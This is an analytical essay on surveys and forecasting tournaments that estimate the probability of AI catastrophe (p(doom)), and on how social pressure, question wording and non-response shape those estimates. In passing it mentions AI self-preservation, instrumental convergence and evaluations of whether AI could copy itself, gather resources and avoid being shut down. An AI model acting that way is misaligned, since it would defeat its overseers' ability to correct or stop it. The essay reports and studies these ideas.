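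Respondents also have to trust the procedure. De Schrijver (2012) tested two online versions in *Sample survey on sensitive topics* and found that people understood forced answers better than the alternative, but had little trust in either. Some people who get heads won't say yes, because it feels like a false confession. If ten of every 100 respondents in the example did this, the share saying yes would drop from 65 to 55 per cent, and the estimate from 30 to 10 per cent. Reiber, in a dissertation on the technique, names imperfect validity and the need for large samples as the two things that limit its use.

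Blair and colleagues found surprisingly few applications in any field. Bensinger, Clarke and colleagues, and AE Studio all asked their survey questions directly.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, pays people for honesty without anyone needing to know the truth. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

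Suppose a survey asks respondents whether their p(doom) is above 50 per cent. If 40 per cent say yes and everyone had predicted that 20 per cent would, "yes" scores ln(40/20), or about 0.69. "No" scores ln(60/80), or about −0.29, because 60 per cent chose it and everyone had predicted 80 per cent.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose people whose p(doom) is above 50 per cent think 40 per cent of their colleagues agree with them, while everyone else guesses 10 per cent, and each group knows roughly what the other will guess.

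- Someone with a high p(doom) expects a true share of 40 per cent and an average prediction of only about 17, because the others will guess too low. They expect 0.83 points for "yes" and −0.24 for "no".
- Someone with a low p(doom) expects a true share of 10 per cent and an average prediction slightly above that. They expect −0.14 points for "yes" and 0.04 for "no".

Each side expects to do better by telling the truth, even though the first group believes it is in the minority. But the incentive is stronger for someone with a high figure, who would expect to lose about 1.07 points by lying, compared with only 0.18 for someone with a low figure.

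The proof that honest answers score best assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief and updates it exactly as probability theory requires. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real group of respondents meets these conditions. Honesty is also the best strategy only if you expect other people to be honest. If everyone in an office expects their colleagues to give the approved figure, giving it may score as well as answering honestly.

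The method has nevertheless worked in experiments. Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. They told some participants that those with truth-serum scores in the top third would each win $25. These people claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group, even when they also stood to earn 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. In another of their studies, the method worked better than asking people to sign a solemn oath.

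The truth serum needs fewer people than randomised response. Prelec's theorem assumes a sample so large that no single answer affects the totals. Weaver and Prelec say that answering honestly is still the best strategy on average in very small groups, though the scores are less stable. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum*, tested it on large online samples and listed social and media pressure among the common causes of dishonest answers.

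AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers collected both opinions and predictions, as the truth serum requires, but it asked for predictions as ratings, not percentages, and donated the same amount to charity whatever people answered. To adapt the method to p(doom), a surveyor would have to divide the estimates into bands, such as under 1 per cent, 1 to 10, 10 to 50 and over 50, and ask respondents what share of their colleagues would choose each.

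Respondents would also have to believe that the scoring works and that nobody will identify them. The payment gives them a reason to be honest but doesn't conceal their answers, and $25 is little compensation for someone who thinks they could lose their job for answering honestly.

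## What surveys of machine-learning researchers found

Most people who build or study AI do not work on its dangers, and concern for their reputations would probably lead them to state lower estimates of catastrophe than they believe. The best-known surveys of their views come from Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts.

### How AI Impacts ran its survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran their largest published survey in October 2023 and described it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal two years later. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

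The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's fears would not affect whether they took part. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team eventually extended the offer to everyone. The survey typically took 16 minutes.

The team promised to anonymise the results, so respondents had little to fear from colleagues. But respondents were not fully anonymous to the team. In the consent form for the previous survey, AI Impacts (2022) told participants that it would receive their location and IP address. A respondent who knew that AI Impacts takes extinction risk seriously might have given a higher figure that its staff would find reasonable.

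### Four questions about extinction

All respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that it would exist one day, they divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent later saw one of three questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the time frame.

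| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" this outcome | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" this outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

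Grace and colleagues chart the means for the three extinction questions but do not print the numbers. The 16.2 per cent figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 14.4 per cent figure comes from Grey and Segerie, who shorten the outcome to "extinction risk" and so leave out the possibility that people survive but lose control.

The median was 10 per cent for the question about losing control of AI, but 5 per cent for the broader question about AI advances ending in disaster. Losing control is only one way they could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Most of the difference between the medians comes from rounding. People tend to write 5 or 10, so the median moves from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half write 10 or more. That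 share was 51 per cent for the question about losing control and 47 per cent for the broader one, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in ten.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

A few people gave very high probabilities, which pull the mean up, and nobody can answer below zero to balance them. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent and the mean 16.4 per cent, both close to the real results for the first question. The two highest answers would account for nearly three-quarters of the mean.

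If those two had ignored the invitation, the mean would have dropped to 5.5 but the median only to 3.5. The median is therefore the safer figure when a survey may have attracted too many worried people.

However, the median is a poor measure for detecting social pressure, because it can stay at 5 per cent even if the most worried respondents considerably understate their estimates. If the same two people had been embarrassed by their estimates and both had written 20, the median would still be 5, while the mean would fall to 8.4.

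### How much the wording matters

Every respondent who reached the end answered both the long-run question and one of the extinction questions. The long-run question's "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction as well as other catastrophes, so its average probability should have been at least as high as that of extinction. It was 9 per cent, against 14 to 16 per cent for two of the extinction questions. The format probably explains most of this gap, because people who have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes assign less to the worst one than people who are asked about it alone.

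The same people answered both kinds of question minutes apart, with the same promise of anonymity, so neither the choice of sample nor fear of colleagues can explain the difference between their answers.

The wording of a question can change answers far more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 study of the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the researchers asked for odds instead, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

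Some AI researchers may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues accept that this could have affected their results, though they think their respondents' training with numbers may have protected against it. On the extinction questions, people who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people who had thought about it little. If unfamiliarity with tiny probabilities were inflating the answers, the first group should have given lower estimates than the second.

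That comparison doesn't show that thinking about AI risk makes people worry, since worried people have more reason to think about it. The article also reports a much larger difference, which is hard to believe. In one table, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome, but in another, the median for the same outcome among people who had thought more was 5 per cent.

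### Who answered and who didn't

When Grace (2024) summarised the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI and may never have opened the survey. Grace responds to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her best evidence comes from respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent, and people with so little interest in the subject would hardly spend 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm.

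Few respondents quit the survey when they reached the questions about extinction, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question got to the end. Only 10 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of advanced AI had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have been safety specialists.

This evidence shows that enthusiasts did not create the 5 per cent median. It does less to rule out the opposite problem, because a researcher who considers all AI forecasts worthless could have deleted even a neutral invitation. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, which she thinks is probably too high.

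In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, but only 15 per cent of those invited responded. Out of every 100 people invited, then, about 9 responded and held that view. For it to be the majority view among all 100, about 41 of the 85 who did not respond, or 49 per cent, would have to share it.

If one in ten non-respondents were sceptics and the rest resembled the respondents, 53 per cent of everyone invited would put the risk at 5 per cent or more, so the median would still be at least 5 per cent. If only a third of non-respondents put the risk that high, the share would be 37 per cent and the median would be below 5 per cent.

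Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented. Neither gap is likely to have changed the result much, because academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate of the chance of extinction, and seniority made little difference to people's views on "extremely bad" outcomes.

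An earlier survey by another team gives the commenter some support. According to Grace and colleagues, in 2019 that team questioned authors from two of the same conferences, and about 20 per cent responded. The median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 per cent. If unconcerned people tend not to respond, one would expect a survey with a higher response rate to produce a lower estimate, as this one did. But AI Impacts' own 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher response rate than its 2023 survey, and its median was 5 per cent.

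Who is invited to take part has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. The audience at a public event at Harvard University, answering a question adapted from AI Impacts, gave an average of about 50 per cent, and median estimates from safety specialists, who answered anonymously, ranged from 10 to 30 per cent. All of these differences could arise without anyone misstating a belief.

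### Results since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the organisation had published none on its blog by May 2026. Its latest published estimates of extinction risk are therefore three years old.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the 2023 question was about optimism rather than policy.

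In May and June 2026 the median expert on a forecasting panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An expert could give that estimate and still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or less.

### Two outlooks among researchers

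*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people to find out why researchers disagree about the danger. Most of the 1,090 people on the mailing list were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded. Despite the title, the main questions asked people how much they agreed with nine statements, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

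Respondents fell into two clusters. Those in the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Those in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

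The clusters are patterns of agreement, and not every respondent fit neatly into one or the other. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

Field also asked people how well they knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer.

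Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation is weak support for this, because much of it may be due to safety researchers, who made up 9 per cent of the sample. They were far less inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.6 on the five-point scale against about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, they alone would produce a correlation close to −0.2. Scepticism may also lead to unfamiliarity, since sceptics have little reason to learn the terminology of a field they think mistaken.

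An experiment in the survey bears more directly on Field's suggestion. Each participant read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. One text was an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If sceptics were unconvinced only because they hadn't seen the arguments, reading one should have changed their opinions more. However, five minutes is a short time to spend reading about the subject, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

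### The one greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to AI Impacts asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

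The analysis covered surveys from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered this question. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and 3.4 per cent fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent for their survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace puts the rate at 4 per cent, which matches the number of people whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed. Both rates are well below AI Impacts' 15 per cent, and O'Donovan's team offered no payment, so non-response is at least as serious a problem for its results as for AI Impacts'.

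The figure of 3 per cent also depends on how answers were sorted into categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. "Alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0) were separate categories. Adding them to the 3 per cent gives at most 10.4 per cent before rounding, since one answer could belong to several categories. About as many people named malicious use, though some of those in the four categories probably had milder problems than extinction in mind.

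Even the narrowest figure is compatible with AI Impacts' results. A 5 per cent chance of extinction within a century averages about 1 in 2,000 a year. Someone who gives that estimate may also see fake videos every day and expect to lose their job within five years, and so name one of those as their greatest worry.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,345 of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, and 86 per cent said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme". In the London team's survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Similarly, 68 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes likelier than bad, but nearly half of that group still gave at least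 a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would choose differently, since a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Few people choose their worries this way, but the mismatch suggests that many researchers are not firmly committed to their 5 per cent estimate. They may have formed it only to answer a survey question.

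### Whether researchers keep their concern quiet

Grace observes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. In the anonymous answers, some researchers say they do. If researchers also share that assumption, the result is pluralistic ignorance in the field.

AI Impacts did not test for this, because it never asked people to predict their colleagues' estimates of extinction. The closest result is that 55 per cent of the 671 people asked thought concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58 per cent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, some must have seen a real chance of disaster and still thought most people who worry about AI were confused. They might well be reluctant to appear worried themselves. But the question didn't specify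 whose concerns or which risks, and Grace and colleagues think respondents may have had the general public in mind.

Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives a better clue. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released, many people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to address the subject. Public expressions of alarm became much more common, but anonymous estimates did not rise. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5 per cent, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents giving 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two conferences had views similar to the rest.

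This is the pattern to expect if speaking out had become less risky and people who were already worried began to do it. It also counts against a cascade of alarm through the wider field, because such a cascade should have raised private estimates. The evidence for hidden concern is still indirect, since the people who signed letters may have been a small minority whose own estimates had risen, and nobody has compared the same researchers' anonymous answers with their public statements.

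The rival explanation is that most researchers say little about extinction because they find the arguments weak or have never studied them. The surveys contain good evidence for this. AI Impacts asked how likely some advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Only one trait, taking action to gain power, had a median estimate below 50 per cent, and it is a central step in a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. In the London survey, about 5 per cent of people who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

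The sceptics in Field's survey also gave reasons. One wrote that current methods do not lead to general AI, and another complained that the reading drew a trend line and assumed it would continue. These respondents wrote anonymously and had no supervisor to impress. Honest doubt explains low anonymous estimates better than social pressure does.

Social pressure could still be one reason they have not studied the arguments. A student whose teachers treat extinction as science fiction has little incentive to read about it, and may then sincerely answer 1 per cent even in an anonymous survey.

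## Whether estimates converge when people argue

If people adjust their p(doom) to fit in with those around them, their estimates should change when they are among different people. Since 2022, researchers have several times put people with very different estimates in contact, given them reasons to listen to each other, and recorded any change in their estimates.

### The persuasion tournament

The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within two years. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours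 a week and promised $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

Everyone first forecast alone. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams, which the organisers later combined so that the two groups had to engage with each other. Finally, participants read another combined team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

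One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by three dates. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians for each group, and for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
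| AI experts, best fifth at predicting others (5 people) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, best fifth at predicting others (16 people) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |

The AI experts' median estimate for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was slightly smaller for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put the chance of that at 12 per cent and the superforecasters at about 2 per cent.

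Months of argument did little to close these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as probability theory requires, and think it more likely that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed.

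The format may also have kept estimates from converging. In the comments on the announcement, one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

Those conditions make the tournament a better test of informational influence than of reputational pressure. A superforecaster who had read an expert's arguments for weeks could have learned from them. But they had little reason to care what an anonymous expert thought of their estimate, because nobody's job or friendships depended on pleasing the other side.

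### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued for measures that avoid this problem by comparing forecasts with each other. The tournament's organisers used one of them, reciprocal scoring, for questions about years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimate and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

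People are paid to predict others' estimates in the hope that, if those others are trying to be accurate, predicting their answers takes much the same research as working out the truth. But this may also reward conformity. Suppose Jun privately believes 20 per cent and expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5 per cent. If the organisers asked for a single number and paid her for matching that median, she would write 0.5 per cent and they would never learn her real estimate. In the tournament she could give 20 per cent as her own estimate and 0.5 per cent as her prediction. Her honesty didn't affect her payment, which is better than paying her to hide her view.

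The scores can favour conformity in another way if readers treat them as a sign of good judgement. In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of extinction. Hadshar suggests that these lower estimates deserve more weight if reciprocal scores reflect accuracy in general, but warns that the method is too new to tell whether they do. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have known what their friends would say.

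Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. That mistake would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI. AE Studio found a similar mistake among alignment researchers and effective altruists, but unlike them, the forecasters in the Karger and Rosenberg study could earn money by guessing correctly.

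Results from real events do not support the low estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

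People who were good at predicting other forecasters tended to give low estimates of extinction, while people who were good at predicting events did not. Thirty-eight questions, many about slow-moving trends, are weak evidence of anyone's skill. But on this evidence, a high reciprocal score may reflect familiarity with other forecasters' views more than insight into AI.

### Eight weeks of closer argument

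Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. The institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants to argue the other side. Many of the concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

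The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Little of even that small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

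Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When the organisers asked the sceptics and the concerned group for the best arguments on each side, their lists closely matched for both sides. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent, but they disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

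The two groups' estimates were close over a thousand years for a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. A sceptic with a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent for this century may therefore be quite pessimistic about AI in the long run, which would not be clear from a list of percentages alone.

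Participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between estimates. This is partly because a sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of their estimate ever rising above 1 per cent. If they did, their present estimate would already be higher.

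Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is the study's most direct evidence of social influence. Rosenberg and colleagues say people might follow their peers out of deference, but think they would more likely treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. The researchers had no way to separate these motives.

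Hinton had lowered his estimate a long way to allow for other people's opinions, but the participants in this study hardly adjusted theirs after weeks of hearing the opposing view from people they could see were well informed. If a sceptic at 0.1 per cent and a concerned participant at 25 per cent had treated each other as equals and averaged their estimates, both would have ended near 12.5 per cent. Participants seem to have been willing to defer to people they already trusted, but not to the other side.

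### Agreement on impact in the expert panel

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

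Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them more than halved. The public's mean barely changed.

The tournament's organisers paid people to persuade each other, but estimates barely converged. On the panel, the two groups' forecasts drew closer over nine months of rapid progress in AI, and the group that had expected less progress moved further. Shared evidence would produce this pattern, but the institute publishes the panel's forecasts, so members could also have adjusted to each other's answers.

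The 2023 debates had already shown that people can agree that AI is important and still disagree about catastrophe. The panel's experts also gave very different estimates of the risk depending on how fast they assumed AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in May and June 2026 their median chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Someone who mentions only one of those numbers could sound complacent or alarmed while reporting their belief honestly.

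One early question asked panel members to predict what the other panellists would think, and the institute corrected its account of the answers after a forum critic objected. Such predictions are easy to score, but they don't measure the forecasters' own beliefs about AI.

### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

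People answered anonymously on their phones. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded". Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both polls.

Their median answer moved from the 40 to 60 per cent band before Soares spoke to the 60 to 80 band afterwards. This makes the change look larger than it was, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Using the middle of each band, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

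The effect depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity. Afterwards, the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates, so the groups were further apart after an hour in the same room. The most likely reason is that newcomers were hearing much of the case for the first time, while people who knew it well had already taken it into account. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, although they had heard only one guest speaker. The experts' fall amounts to two people changing their answers, which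 could easily be chance.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour on some other topic, or after a talk by a sceptic. Forty people answered only the first poll. If they all stayed and kept their original views, the share who moved up would be 22 per cent instead of 33. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may also feel they ought to report being persuaded. Anonymity keeps their neighbours from seeing their answers, but they may still want to be polite. The second poll followed immediately, so it can't show whether the change outlasted the evening.

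Attendance was voluntary, and the book's title is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The high starting estimates mostly reflect who comes to such an event and what they say when told to assume that nobody restrains the companies. They are weak evidence of what people at Harvard or the public believe. Comparing the two sets of answers is more useful because the same people gave both. It suggests that a persuasive speaker can raise the private estimates of people who know little or a moderate amount about the subject, as a cascade would require, but has much less effect on people who already know it well.

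### One cascade or several

Persistent disagreement is strong evidence against a single cascade among everyone who thinks seriously about AI risk. If there were one, well-informed people's estimates should not still differ more than a hundredfold after two months of argument.

But each group could have its own norm. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A participant concerned about AI who lowered their estimate to 1 per cent might have had to justify the change to friends, and so might a superforecaster who raised theirs to 20 per cent. Each would have had more to lose among friends than to gain from strangers in the study, so pressure within the groups could keep their estimates apart.

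The estimates within each group don't seem to follow a strict norm. At the end of the 2023 debates, the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent. The sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, which is a narrow range in percentage points but a 20,000-fold difference. Any norms would have to be loose, such as "take this seriously" and "don't be carried away".

The organisers had also chosen people for their disagreement. The sceptics' estimates did not overlap with the concerned group's at the start or at the end. Selection explains the original gap without any social norm, and Rosenberg and colleagues found differences in outlook that could explain why it lasted. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has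 often been fatal to others.

Those outlooks might come from the company people keep, and the debates could not settle whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to assign newcomers at random to spend months with one group or the other, then collect their estimates both publicly and anonymously. If the newcomers' public estimates moved towards those of their group but their anonymous estimates did not, the cause would be reputation.

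### Whether specialists gain from high estimates

In a forum discussion of the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates, one commenter argued more simply that safety researchers have a strong incentive to make the risk look high, because their jobs and status depend on it being high.

Others replied that anyone who wanted to become rich or famous would be unlikely to choose AI safety, and that people with these skills could easily find other work. One of them thought status was a more plausible motive than job security. Another objected that the argument could too easily be used against AI developers, who gain money and admiration if people think the risk is low. The same argument could be made equally well against specialists in nuclear war or climate change.

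Selection could produce the same gap without anyone exaggerating, particularly if forecasters who come to think the risk is large leave forecasting to work on it.

In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. An AI researcher gains nothing professionally from a frightening forecast about nuclear weapons, so at least part of the difference between estimates must come from a more general readiness to expect disaster. But the gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider for AI than for the other risks, so professional interest and specialist knowledge may also contribute.

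### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard all of these numbers. They accept that firm evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much on preparing for alien invasions.

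They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike using physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that putting a number on a judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

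A good forecasting record doesn't validate the estimate, because skill at predicting rare events is very hard to establish. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance to each of twenty unrelated disasters and another gives 0.38 per cent. If none of the twenty happens, that result is only 1.7 times as likely on the second forecaster's figures as on the first's, which barely helps anyone choose between them.

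A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let others see who predicts AI progress accurately. They do, and the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks are a good example. But in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose estimate of extinction to trust, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on the question that matters most here.

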